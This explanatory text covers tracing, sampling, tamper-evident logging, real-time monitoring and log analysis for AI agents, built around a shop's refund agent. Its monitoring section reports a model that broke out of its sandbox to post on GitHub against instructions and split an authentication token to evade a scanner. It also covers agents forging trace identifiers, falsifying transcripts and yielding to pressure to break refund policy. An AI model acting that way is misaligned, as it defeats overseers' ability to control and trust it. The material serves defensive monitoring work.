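Waiting for each span to reach the store would slow an agent down, so most programs collect finished spans in a memory buffer and send them in batches. In advice published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, a team that runs agents in production holds that a tool call should never wait for the tracing system. If the store is unreachable, the team loses telemetry but its agents keep working.

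OpenTelemetry's *Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions*, part of the documentation for its C++ library, gives a default buffer size of 2,048 spans. The library normally sends the buffered spans every five seconds, and it drops new ones when the buffer is full. If each of the shop's runs has about 40 spans, for 20 tool calls and 20 model calls, the shop produces 400,000 spans a day, or 4.6 a second. If the store stopped accepting data, a single process handling all of these spans would fill its buffer in about seven minutes.

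A crash is worse in one respect, because it can lose the records from just before it, which are the most likely to explain it. An orderly shutdown can empty the buffer first, but a crash may lose up to five seconds of finished spans (about 23 at the shop's average rate) and every span still in progress.

The Go library can make the program wait when the buffer is full instead of dropping spans, though its documentation on pkg.go.dev warns of a severe effect on performance. The CNCF team's preference for speed makes sense for most spans, but for a refund, a delay of a few milliseconds matters less than being unable to trace the payment. The harness could write the request and the permission decision to its local disk before calling the payment service, and a separate program could send the file to the store later.

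A saved record can still arrive too late to be accepted. Dynatrace, a monitoring company, accepts a span only if it arrives within 60 minutes of ending. If the shop's connection failed for two hours, the spans from the first hour would be too old by the time the connection returned. The warehouse's report on the tablet came 23 days after run 7902, so it has to be a new event with its own date and the run's identifier.

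Numbering the events in each run makes some losses visible. If the store has events 1 to 5 and event 7, number 6 is missing. If a crash destroyed the last three events, there would be no gap in the numbers, and an engineer would notice only that the run had no event marking its end.

Retries can create duplicate records. Suppose the store saves a batch of events, but the network fails before its confirmation reaches the harness. The harness sends the batch again, and the store now has two records of one £60 refund. To prevent this, the harness can give each event a unique identifier when it occurs, and the store can ignore any identifier it already has. This makes saving an event idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting events that merely look alike would be a poor substitute, because the shop may really have paid the customer twice.

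The refund also needs its own identifier. Under the 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a client that loses its connection while waiting for a reply must repeat the request under a new request identifier. Two requests for one refund would then look separate, and the payment service might pay both. If the harness includes an identifier for the intended refund in the tool's arguments, a payment service that supports such identifiers can recognise the second request as a repeat.

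### Deciding which runs to keep

Sampling means keeping the records of only some runs, usually to save money. The system decides whether to keep a run's records either at the start of the run (head sampling) or at its end (tail sampling).

Head sampling uses few resources because the system doesn't have to hold a run's records while waiting for a decision. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, the usual method computes the decision from the trace identifier and the chosen percentage of traces to keep. Every program that uses the same rule then makes the same choice about a given trace, so the store gets whole traces.

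A small random sample is good for measuring common events, and OpenTelemetry rightly notes that 1% of a large volume can often represent the rest very accurately. If the shop keeps 1% of its 300,000 monthly runs, it has 3,000 runs with 60,000 tool calls. At an error rate of 0.5%, about 300 of those calls would be errors, give or take 17, which is enough for a good estimate.

The same sample is of little use for finding unauthorised refunds. The shop has about 30 bad runs a month, and each has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that none is stored is 0.99^30, or about 74%. To have a 95% chance of storing at least one, the shop would have to keep about 9.5% of its runs, or keep sampling at 1% for about ten months.

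Sampling works much worse when several agents decide independently. If each of the shop's four agents keeps a random 10% of its own records, the probability that all four keep a given run is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. On an average day, about 3,440 runs would leave at least one fragment in the store, but only one would leave a complete trace. If the first agent decided for all four, the shop would get about 1,000 complete traces with the same storage. An agent can pass on its decision through the flag at the end of the traceparent line, but W3C treats the flag as a recommendation because a busy service may have to record less.

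Sampling also distorts counts unless the store has the sampling rate. Engineers at Elastic found, in *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry*, that traffic charts were wrong because they counted only the traces that had been kept. They fixed this by sending the sampling probability with each trace, so that the store can count a trace kept at 1% as 100 traces. This corrects the total on average, but estimates for rare events vary widely. At that rate, the shop would estimate 100 bad runs for the month if the sample contained one, and zero if it contained none.

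Tail sampling can use what happened during a run to decide whether to keep it. The shop might keep every run with an error, every run longer than five minutes and every run with a refund above £500. The sampler has to hold all of a run's spans until it decides, so the memory it needs depends on how many runs are in progress. With 10,000 runs a day, about seven would be in progress at a time if each lasted a minute, and more than 3,300 if each lasted eight hours. According to OpenTelemetry, busy systems can need dozens or even hundreds of machines for this, and a sampler that cannot keep up may have to switch to a simpler method. The shop could then lose runs its rules were meant to keep, at the busiest time of the day.

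The rules are a more serious limitation because someone has to define in advance which runs are interesting. Tail sampling exports "a predetermined subset" of traces, in the words of an OpenTelemetry article. Run 7902 had no error and took the usual time, so a sampler that checked only for errors and delays would drop it within minutes, about three weeks before the warehouse noticed that the tablet was missing. A rule for large refunds would keep that run, but not one in which the agent wrongly told a customer that she wasn't entitled to a refund. Adding a small random sample gives unforeseen failures some chance of being kept, though for rare ones the chance is as poor as before.

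The shop has little reason to sample its traces. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling from about 1,000 traces a second and perhaps avoiding it at tens of small traces a second or fewer. The shop produces about one every nine seconds. Agent traces can be large, but even at 200 kilobytes each, a year's worth would total about 730 gigabytes, which is not much for a business of that size. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* goes further and advises against sampling calls to language models and agents. That seems right for agents that spend money or change data. A company with far more traffic could still keep a few structured fields from every run, such as order numbers and amounts, and sample only the full text.

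Some companies may also let an agent choose the sampling policy. One of the agents that Siddharth and colleagues built does this, after asking the user. In tests with simulated systems, it completed 22 of 30 scenarios and picked the best method in five of the nine cases where it applied a policy. Such an agent affects what people can later learn about other systems, so its changes to the policy should also be recorded.

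### What the store shortens, hides or deletes

A stored run may still lose its content. The note after call 4 read "Return confirmed, order 1042" in the good run and "Return confirmed, order 1024" in the bad one. The table shows what remains of the two notes under four common treatments.

| Treatment | What the store has | What an engineer can still learn | What she cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
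| Truncation to 20 characters | "Return confirmed, or" for both | The agent believed that a return had arrived | Which order the agent had in mind |
| Redaction of all numbers | "Return confirmed, order [number]" for both | The agent linked the return to some order | Whether it was the right order |
| A hash in place of the text | Two different fingerprints | The notes were not identical | What either note said |
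| Expiry after 14 days | Nothing from the 15th day on | Only what other records reveal | Whether there was a note at all |

Truncation affects long texts most, and an agent's prompts are often very long. Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits* gives a maximum of 64 KiB, or very roughly 16,000 tokens of English, for a single field sent through one of its interfaces. A longer prompt has to be split, shortened or stored elsewhere. If the program keeps only the beginning, it will usually preserve the standing instructions and lose the latest tool results. The engineer could then confirm that the returns policy was in the context, but could not tell which return record the model had just read. Storing the original length next to the shortened text helps prevent readers from mistaking the cut for the end of the prompt.

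Limits on the number of fields can be harder to notice. The tracing library documented in HexDocs' *Otel.Trace.SpanLimits* discards fields above the limit and gives at most one warning per span. In one situation, Google Cloud keeps 1,024 fields, selected by a method that can give different results each time, and discards the rest. Two identical runs could then be stored with different fields, and an engineer might mistake this for a difference in the agent's behaviour.

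Redaction removes or replaces sensitive text, such as a password or a customer's address. The CNCF team removes sensitive content from tool outputs before logging them, because logged credentials are themselves a security risk. Nobody can then recover the original text from the log. The shop could reduce this loss by replacing each order number with a consistent code, such as "order A" for 1042 and "order B" for 1024. An engineer could then see that the agent had confused two orders, but not which customers they belonged to.

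Hashes can also support comparisons without revealing the text. The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues stores a hash of each message, optional hashes of prompts and tool arguments, and short previews of the text. If the hashes at both ends of a handoff match, the message arrived unchanged. To compare order numbers, the shop would have to hash the number as a separate field, because the hashes of the whole note and the return record would differ even if both contained the same number. A simple hash also hides short values poorly. There are only 10,000 four-digit order numbers, so anyone with the log could hash them all and look for a match. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

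Once a record expires, nobody can use it to investigate a problem discovered later. With a limit of 14 days, the shop would have deleted the records of run 7902 nine days before the warehouse reported the tablet missing. Companies often keep daily totals longer than the events behind them, so a chart could still show that refunds rose in March after the company had deleted the events that might explain the rise. The shop should therefore keep refund records for longer than its slowest check takes, within legal limits.

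### Protecting records from later changes

An engineer also needs some assurance that nobody has altered the records. Append-only storage helps by accepting new entries but no edits or deletions. The CNCF team uses an append-only record for tool calls, governance decisions and memory operations. However, an administrator who can change the storage settings may be able to remove the restriction.

A hash chain makes changes detectable even if it cannot prevent them. The logging program computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

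hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. Suppose someone changes the permission decision in the sixth record of run 7902 from "allowed" to "denied". The sixth hash no longer matches, and correcting it changes every later hash. Somebody with full control of the log could still recompute the whole chain, or cut off its last entries, and leave no inconsistency. The shop therefore needs to send the latest hash to a separate system regularly, perhaps every minute. A forger would then have to find different entries that produce the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a modern function such as SHA-256.

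If the chain matches an independently stored hash, the entries up to that point have not changed since the shop stored the hash. The match does not show that the entries were true when the program wrote them, or that the log is complete. The chain would still match if the agent's note was wrong from the start. It would also match if the harness never emitted an event for a second refund, or if a full buffer dropped the event before it reached the log.

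An agent that can write to its own log can add a false entry before the program computes the hash, so the recorder should run on a machine the agent cannot control, under an account whose password the agent does not have. The falsified transcripts of July 2026 showed that agents' records need this protection. A gateway that receives the refund request can write the entry itself instead of relying on the agent's description of what it did.

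Identifiers supplied by callers also need checking, because they can be forged. W3C warns that an attacker could give unrelated requests the same trace identifier, which would make the monitoring data unusable. An agent that copied the identifier of run 7731 onto its own requests could make its refunds appear to belong to a different customer's run. The shop can detect the mismatch if the gateway records which account made each call, based on the password or key sent with it, but only if each agent has its own account.

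## Monitoring an agent while it acts

Even complete records with the right identifiers can arrive too late to stop a payment. To prevent the £600 refund in run 7902, the shop would have had to find the mistake and act while it could still stop the payment.

### From an event to a response

Real-time monitoring is a loop of five steps. At call 17 of the bad run, it could work like this:

1. Event: the harness records that the agent has asked to refund £600 on order 1024.
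2. Check: a program searches the run's earlier results for a confirmed return of order 1024.
3. Verdict: the program finds a return only for order 1042, so the request fails the check.
4. Alert or block: the harness either refuses the call, or executes it and sends a message to the person on duty.
5. Response: after a block, the agent looks up the right order and tries again. After an alert, the person on duty tries to cancel the refund.

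Engineers also have to decide what happens if the check produces no result, for example because the returns database is down. The harness can let the call through ("fail open") or refuse it until the check works again ("fail closed"). The shop would probably refuse refunds and allow order lookups, since a late refund does less harm than a wrong one and a lookup changes nothing.

Blocking checks slow down every call they cover, while checks that only raise alerts can run in parallel with the agent. OpenAI advises developers to use blocking checks when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more. In its toolkit for building agents, checks on the user's message run in parallel by default, and OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time a message fails the check. With this default, a shop's agent could pay a refund before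 the check rejects the message requesting it.

Another option is to pause only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a second check examines it, then resumes or blocks it. Most users never experience the delay, but if the classifier misses something, the second check doesn't run.

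What happens after a block also affects how disruptive a mistaken one is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that judges risky actions before the coding agent executes them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without trying to get round the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks a person to take over, or ends the process if nobody is available.

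### The timing condition

An alert can prevent harm only if

emission delay + detection delay + response time < time from the first sign to the irreversible effect

The emission delay is the time a record of the first sign takes to reach the monitor. The detection delay runs from the record's arrival until the alert. The response time runs from the alert until somebody or something stops the action.

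In run 7902, the first sign of the problem was the wrong note at 15:20:16, 34 seconds before the payment. Suppose the harness exports its records every five seconds, a model grader (a language model that scores or classifies runs) needs four seconds, and an automatic stop takes one. The run would then stop within ten seconds of the note, in time to prevent the payment, if the grader detected the swapped digits in the note. If it detected the problem only from the refund request at 15:20:49, one second before the payment, the stop could come nine seconds late. A person who takes five minutes to open the alert would be too late in either case.

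A blocking check avoids this race. If it takes four seconds, the refund is four seconds late, but the payment cannot happen first.

The shop can also delay the point at which a refund becomes irreversible. If refunds settle within seconds, the money may be gone before anyone reads an alert. If the payment service collected refunds and sent them to the banks at 18:00, staff would have more than two and a half hours to cancel the one in run 7902, and a five-minute response would be quick enough. Holding only refunds above £500 would protect the largest sums and make few customers wait.

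Much slower monitoring can be enough when misuse builds up over days. For example, a customer might discover that the agent sometimes accepts a postage receipt in place of the warehouse's confirmation. He claims one £60 refund on Monday with a false receipt, then uses the same receipt from other accounts for two claims on Tuesday, four on Wednesday, eight on Thursday and 16 on Friday. If a search for repeated receipts runs at 2 a.m. every night and staff act on the results at 9 a.m., they would close the loophole on Wednesday morning, nearly a day after the first repeated receipt. The shop would lose the first three refunds, or £180, but could prevent the other 28, worth £1,680. A much faster monitor that checked one run at a time could miss all 31 claims, because each receipt looks normal on its own.

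Response time includes the time a stop command takes to reach the agent. On Toruk's platform, this delay depends on how often the agent checks for commands.

### What an unfinished run can establish

However fast a monitor is, it cannot reach a verdict on some rules during a run. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks programs as they run, offers a way to identify these rules. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) points out that a monitor can observe only the steps a system has taken so far, called a finite prefix of its behaviour. The rule may concern everything the system will ever do.

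A common approach therefore uses three verdicts, which *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) defines using good and bad prefixes. Let L be the set of complete runs that obey the rule, u the steps so far, and uw those steps followed by some continuation w.

- If uw is outside L for every possible w, then u is a bad prefix and the verdict is "false".
- If uw is in L for every possible w, then u is a good prefix and the verdict is "true".
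- Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

A verdict of true or false is final, because it already allows for everything that could happen next.

An agent breaks the rule "no refund without approval" the first time it issues a refund without prior approval, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. Until then, the verdict is inconclusive, even if the agent has behaved perfectly, because its next call could break the rule. A green light on a dashboard can therefore only mean that no violation has happened so far.

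Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if every violation happens at some identifiable step. In the 1980s, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider contrasted safety properties with liveness properties, which any finite run can still go on to satisfy. They proved that every property of single runs combines a safety part and a liveness part. For example, the rule "the case stays open until the customer has an answer" requires that nobody closes the case before answering, which is the safety part, and that an answer eventually comes, which is the liveness part.

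The rule "Every complaint is eventually answered" has only a liveness part. A complaint that has waited a month could still be answered tomorrow, so the rule has not failed. Nor can anyone confirm the rule while the service continues, because the next complaint might never be answered. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) calls a prefix "ugly" if no finite continuation can turn it into a good or bad one. By this definition, the prefix is already ugly before the first complaint arrives, so no monitor can ever reach a verdict on the rule. Adding a deadline makes failure detectable. "Every complaint is answered within 48 hours" fails 48 hours after the first neglected complaint, though the monitor needs a timer because no event marks the failure.

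| Rule | Earliest point at which it can fail | Earliest point at which a monitor can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No refund without approval | The first unapproved refund | The end of the run |
| The agent opens the return record at some point | The end of the run | When the agent opens it |
| The case stays open until the customer has an answer | When someone closes the case too early | When the customer gets an answer |
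| Every complaint is eventually answered | Never, while the service continues | Never, while the service continues |
| Every complaint is answered within 48 hours | 48 hours after the first neglected complaint | Never, while the service continues |

A property is monitorable if, from every point in a run, some finite continuation would produce a definite verdict. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that safety and co-safety properties are monitorable. A co-safety property is one that a finite run can confirm, such as the rule about opening the return record. But a monitorable property may not get a verdict in every run. If an agent always obeys the refund rule, the monitor won't reach a verdict on that rule before the run ends.

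*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a version with two extra verdicts for inconclusive cases, "presumably true" and "presumably false". The complaint rule would be presumably false while one complaint was still open, and presumably true once somebody answered it. These verdicts could help staff decide which cases to look at first, but they are a weak reason to block anything because the next event may reverse them.

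Enforcing a rule requires more than detecting violations. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt it. The monitor has to halt the program just before the forbidden step, based only on the steps so far, and it must be able to prevent that step. Halting the agent stops an unapproved refund, but it does not enforce the 48-hour rule, because the complaint would remain unanswered and the clock would keep running. To enforce that rule, the shop needs a system that adds an action, such as passing the complaint to an employee after 40 hours.

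Other requirements apply to several runs together. Suppose two customers report the same fault in the same lamp, and the agent refunds one and sends the other to the manufacturer. Either decision may look defensible alone, but if the shop requires equal treatment, someone can detect the violation only by comparing the two runs. Michael Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties. Another example is an average response time below one minute, which a single slow run does not violate by itself. A monitor that looks at one run at a time cannot check these requirements, even if it reads the whole transcript. It would need memory shared across runs, such as the list of receipts that revealed the false refund claims.

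### Rules, anomaly detection and model graders

Four kinds of check could judge the refund agent's calls. The delays in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | What it compares | Usual delay | Result in run 7902 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Fields in the request with stored values | Milliseconds | Stops the refund, if someone has written a rule that compares the order numbers |
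| Anomaly detection | The run with statistics from earlier runs | Milliseconds to minutes | May flag the large amount; finds nothing odd about the sequence of calls |
| Model grader on one action | The request with a written policy | A second or more | Probably passes a valid request for a real order |
| Model grader on the sequence so far | The whole transcript with a written policy | Several seconds, rising with length | May find that the return was for a different order |

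A fixed rule works best when engineers can state exactly what must be true. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it covers only the faults someone thought of. Anomaly detection can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated, but it measures only how unusual a run is. It can therefore flag legitimate activity, such as when a sale doubles the number of refunds, and miss a mistake that an agent makes every day, because the repetition makes the mistake look normal.

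Model graders can apply a policy that is hard to reduce to fields, such as "do not pressure a customer to accept a voucher". Reading the whole sequence of calls gives them more evidence but uses many more tokens than grading each call separately. If each call adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, grading the 20 calls of a run separately takes about 20,000 tokens. Rereading everything after each call takes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 210,000. For a run of 2,000 calls, rereading takes about a thousand times as many tokens as grading separately. Providers may charge less for text they have already processed, which would reduce the cost of rereading. The shop could also grade the sequence after every fifth call, which would take 50,000 tokens per 20-call run, but the agent could then make up to four more calls after a violation before the next check.

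More context can make a grader worse. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removed the tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

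In run 7902, such a classifier would receive the customer's request about headphones, the lookup of the return for order 1042 and the refund request for order 1024, so it could still detect the mismatch. But it could not tell whether the return was marked "received" or "in transit", because that was in a tool result. A fixed rule that queries the warehouse would supply this information. Anthropic has since added similar checks. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the system now checks whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything to it, because the same command can be routine or a leak depending on the destination.

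### Why OpenAI began to monitor whole sequences

Reading the sequence matters most for agents that work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when its staff used such a model internally. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it was told to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's public rules asked for submissions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it. A monitor would have had up to an hour to prevent this disclosure, which could not be undone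 afterwards.

A second case shows the weakness of checking actions one at a time. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared as one string. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

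OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The example supports this: engineers could improve the scanner, but they would have to anticipate every disguise, while someone reading the whole sequence would only have to recognise that the agent was still trying to do what a check had just blocked.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory (all the steps so far) for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI also turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and made sessions easier for users to inspect.

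To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that every miss was low severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since OpenAI gives no numbers and the model may not have misbehaved in the same way during the replay. The severity ratings are also debatable. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on a machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but it would not have counted any that the monitor missed.

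Coverage then grew quickly, particularly after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI says that by September its internal monitoring covered all use of Astra with tools, including in evaluations and training, and could page people who could stop the work. OpenAI also extended a similar system to outside customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this comes "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

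For customers, coverage depends on how their software connects to the model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the system can stop a conversation in the Responses API only if the requests preserve enough context for it to recognise the next one as a continuation. Other requests through this API can produce alerts but no automatic stop. The system does not cover the separate Chat Completions interface, because, OpenAI says, that interface does not let Astra reason and use tools at the same time.

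The monitor also runs alongside the agent and does not block each action in advance. OpenAI warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. If the shop built its support agent on Astra, it would still need its own blocking check for refunds. OpenAI recommends that developers keep human approval for consequential actions.

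### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the shop buys a monitor that flags 95% of bad runs and only 1% of good ones. With 10,000 runs a day and one bad run among them on average, it should produce

0.95 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 101 flags a day

of which about one is real. If each takes five minutes to review, an employee would spend more than eight hours a day to find roughly one bad refund. After dismissing dozens of false alarms in a row, she might well dismiss the real one too.

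The reason is the base rate, the share of all runs that are bad. If r is the recall (the share of bad runs the monitor flags), f the share of good runs it flags by mistake and b the base rate, then the precision, the share of flags that are real, is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

For the shop, b is 0.0001 and the precision is about 0.9%. Even perfect recall would add only one real flag every 20 days. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of good runs would reduce the total to about 11 flags a day and raise the precision to nearly 9%. For half the flags to be real, the monitor could flag only about one good run in 10,500.

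Checking each call separately makes the problem worse. If a check wrongly flags 1% of good calls, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the 20 calls in a good run is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, which is more than 1,800 good runs a day. The errors probably cluster, because an angry customer may make several calls in the same run look suspicious. Clustering would reduce the number of flagged runs, but the check would still wrongly flag about 2,000 calls a day. To keep false alarms at 1% of runs with independent errors, the check could flag only about 0.05% of good calls.

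False alarms are the most severe problem for the rarest and worst behaviour. OpenAI's monitor grades behaviour from 0 to 4, and reserves level 4 for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, every level 4 alert so far has been a false alarm or has come from an artificial test of the monitor. Whoever receives the next one has good reason to expect another false alarm, but the level can still be useful because a single true case could matter enormously.

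### Ways to reduce false alarms, and their costs

One remedy is to run the checks in two stages. A fast first check covers every relevant action, and a slower, more careful one covers only the actions the first flags. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code works this way. The first stage gives a one-word answer and has instructions to err towards blocking. The second stage gets the same material but reasons before it answers.

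On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged. On 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

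If the shop's 3,000 daily refund requests produced the same error rates, the first stage alone would wrongly flag about 255 a day and the full system about 12. Roughly one in 15 of the full system's blocks would be correct, compared with one in a hundred, but about one bad refund in six would go through. The shop could do better with the exact rule that compares the order number with the warehouse's records. Its false alarms would come mainly from returns that the warehouse had logged late. With three such false alarms a day, about one block in four would be correct. The rule would miss a bad refund only if the warehouse's records were wrong.

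Grading flags by severity lets people read the most serious ones first, though it does not remove false alarms. OpenAI's figures for Astra show how much this can reduce the urgent work. Before release, OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from inside the company, had Astra produce the final turn of each with simulated tool results, and ran its monitor on the outcome. The monitor flagged 13.62% of the tasks at level 1 or 2, for faults such as overstating success, and only 34 tasks (0.063%) at level 3 or above. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 flags at level 3 or above on the same tasks.

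At Astra's rates, the shop's 10,000 runs would yield about 1,360 minor flags and six serious ones a day. One person could read the six carefully, but a serious problem graded as minor may wait for days or never be read. OpenAI's figures are also counts of what the monitor flagged, so they do not show how many of the 34 were real.

The shop could also limit blocks to actions that are hard to reverse. Of the 20 calls in run 7902, only the refund moved money. A check that could block only refund requests would, at a 1% false-alarm rate, stop about 30 good calls a day instead of 2,000. Anthropic applies the same principle to Claude Code. Its classifier skips file reads because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder because the user can review and undo them.

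This matters even more when the check is a person. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one of their permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and people in a test environment may be less careful than they would be with their own code, so the gap in real use could be smaller. But the decline within sessions is a good reason to ask for approval rarely. For example, the shop's manager would probably review five large refunds a day more carefully than 3,000 of every size.

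The drawback of this approach is that nothing blocks the other calls, and some of them can be undone only for a limited time. For example, the agent can correct a wrong delivery address in a second, but only before the van leaves with the parcel. The shop would therefore have to choose which calls to block based on how long it has to undo each one, and review that list whenever the warehouse or the payment service becomes faster.

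## Analysing logs after the run

A reviewer who opens run 7902 a month later knows that the tablet never came back to the warehouse, and she can compare the run with about 300,000 others from the same month. She might find a pattern that nobody could detect from a single run, for example that in most of the bad refunds the customer had two orders whose numbers used the same digits.

She can also ask new questions, such as whether the agent ever refunded an order the customer hadn't mentioned. Two large investigations in 2026 relied on stored records this way. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, investigated the Hugging Face attack.

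But she is too late to stop the refund, and she can search only what the system recorded. Knowing that the refund was wrong can also mislead her, because ordinary steps may then look like warning signs. It helps to read some runs before learning how they ended.

### Why outcomes are not enough

Outcomes alone can give a false impression of an agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this in a case close to the shop's, described in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They studied 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, where an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under a written policy. On average, the agents had a 20.8% chance of completing a task correctly in all five of five attempts. Kirgis and colleagues then looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, asked model graders whether the agents' answers should have counted as correct,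 and checked each task by hand.

Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these 25 tasks, the average rose to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that the agents had about a 1.6% chance of passing an excluded task five times in a row. Excluding any 25 equally hard tasks would have roughly doubled the score, so the result depends on whether the tasks were faulty. The manual check makes this plausible, as does the fact that another team had already found many of the same faults.

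The transcripts also showed a weakness that did not appear in the scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. A model grader flagged runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores.

### From a question to a count

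*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) sets out a procedure based on current practice at several organisations that test AI, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. The shop could follow the procedure to find out how often its agent tells customers that a return has arrived when the warehouse has not confirmed it.

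The analyst begins with a broad question, such as "Does the agent mislead customers about returns?", and decides how the answer will be used. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the intended use determines which errors matter. If the shop wants to find a few serious incidents, it should worry most about missing one, because staff can easily dismiss false alarms by hand. If it wants to measure how false claims affect complaints, both missed cases and false alarms can distort the result.

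The next step is to choose the runs. Dubois and colleagues suggest removing incomplete runs where the purpose allows it, but the shop should count them first, since a run may have crashed because of the problem under study. For a first reading, they recommend a mix of short and long runs, successes and failures, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. This mix is good for discovering problems, but to estimate how common they are, the shop needs a random sample or one with known selection rates.

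After reading some transcripts by hand, staff can search the rest. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues wanted to know how often models had refused to attempt cybersecurity tasks. They first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others because the models refused in many ways. Staff can also have a language model summarise the mistakes in each transcript and then group the summaries. The groups help staff decide what to count, but their sizes are not yet reliable counts.

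To get one, the shop can write a definition and have a model grader apply it to every run. Dubois and colleagues used four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They recommend including examples of what does and doesn't fit, asking for an explanation before the verdict, and requiring the grader to cite the passage it relied on. Citations matter because graders sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. Some of their graders also began to carry out the task in the transcript instead of grading it, until the team changed the instructions.

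People then have to label a sample of runs by hand, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and compare the results. The sample must include runs the grader did not flag, or nobody will find the cases it missed. Dubois and colleagues checked 400 transcripts and reported an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 out of 1. Their grader chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. Refusal is fairly objective, and one researcher could label it alone. The shop should not expect the same accuracy when the grader judges whether an agent "pressured" a customer. According to Dubois and colleagues, it is still an open question how large the sample needs to be.

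Even with these scores, the researchers changed the definition after the check. Some models had abandoned a task by claiming that it was impossible, so the researchers counted this as indirect refusal too and ran the grader again. The shop would probably find similar cases, such as "it should be with us by now", which might or might not count as a claim that the return has arrived. It should regrade all the runs after each change, and set aside some hand-labelled ones for a final test.

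Once the labels are reliable, the shop can compare them with outcomes. If customers complain after 6% of the runs with a false claim and 2% of the others, complaints are three times as common after a false claim. That doesn't prove the claims caused the complaints, because impatient customers may both press the agent for an answer and complain more often. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal conclusions without an experiment or something close to one.

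### Inspect Scout and Docent

An agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, a research organisation that makes an analysis tool called Docent. When CAISI looked for cheating in its evaluations, it used language models to review the transcripts because it found reading them all by hand infeasible.

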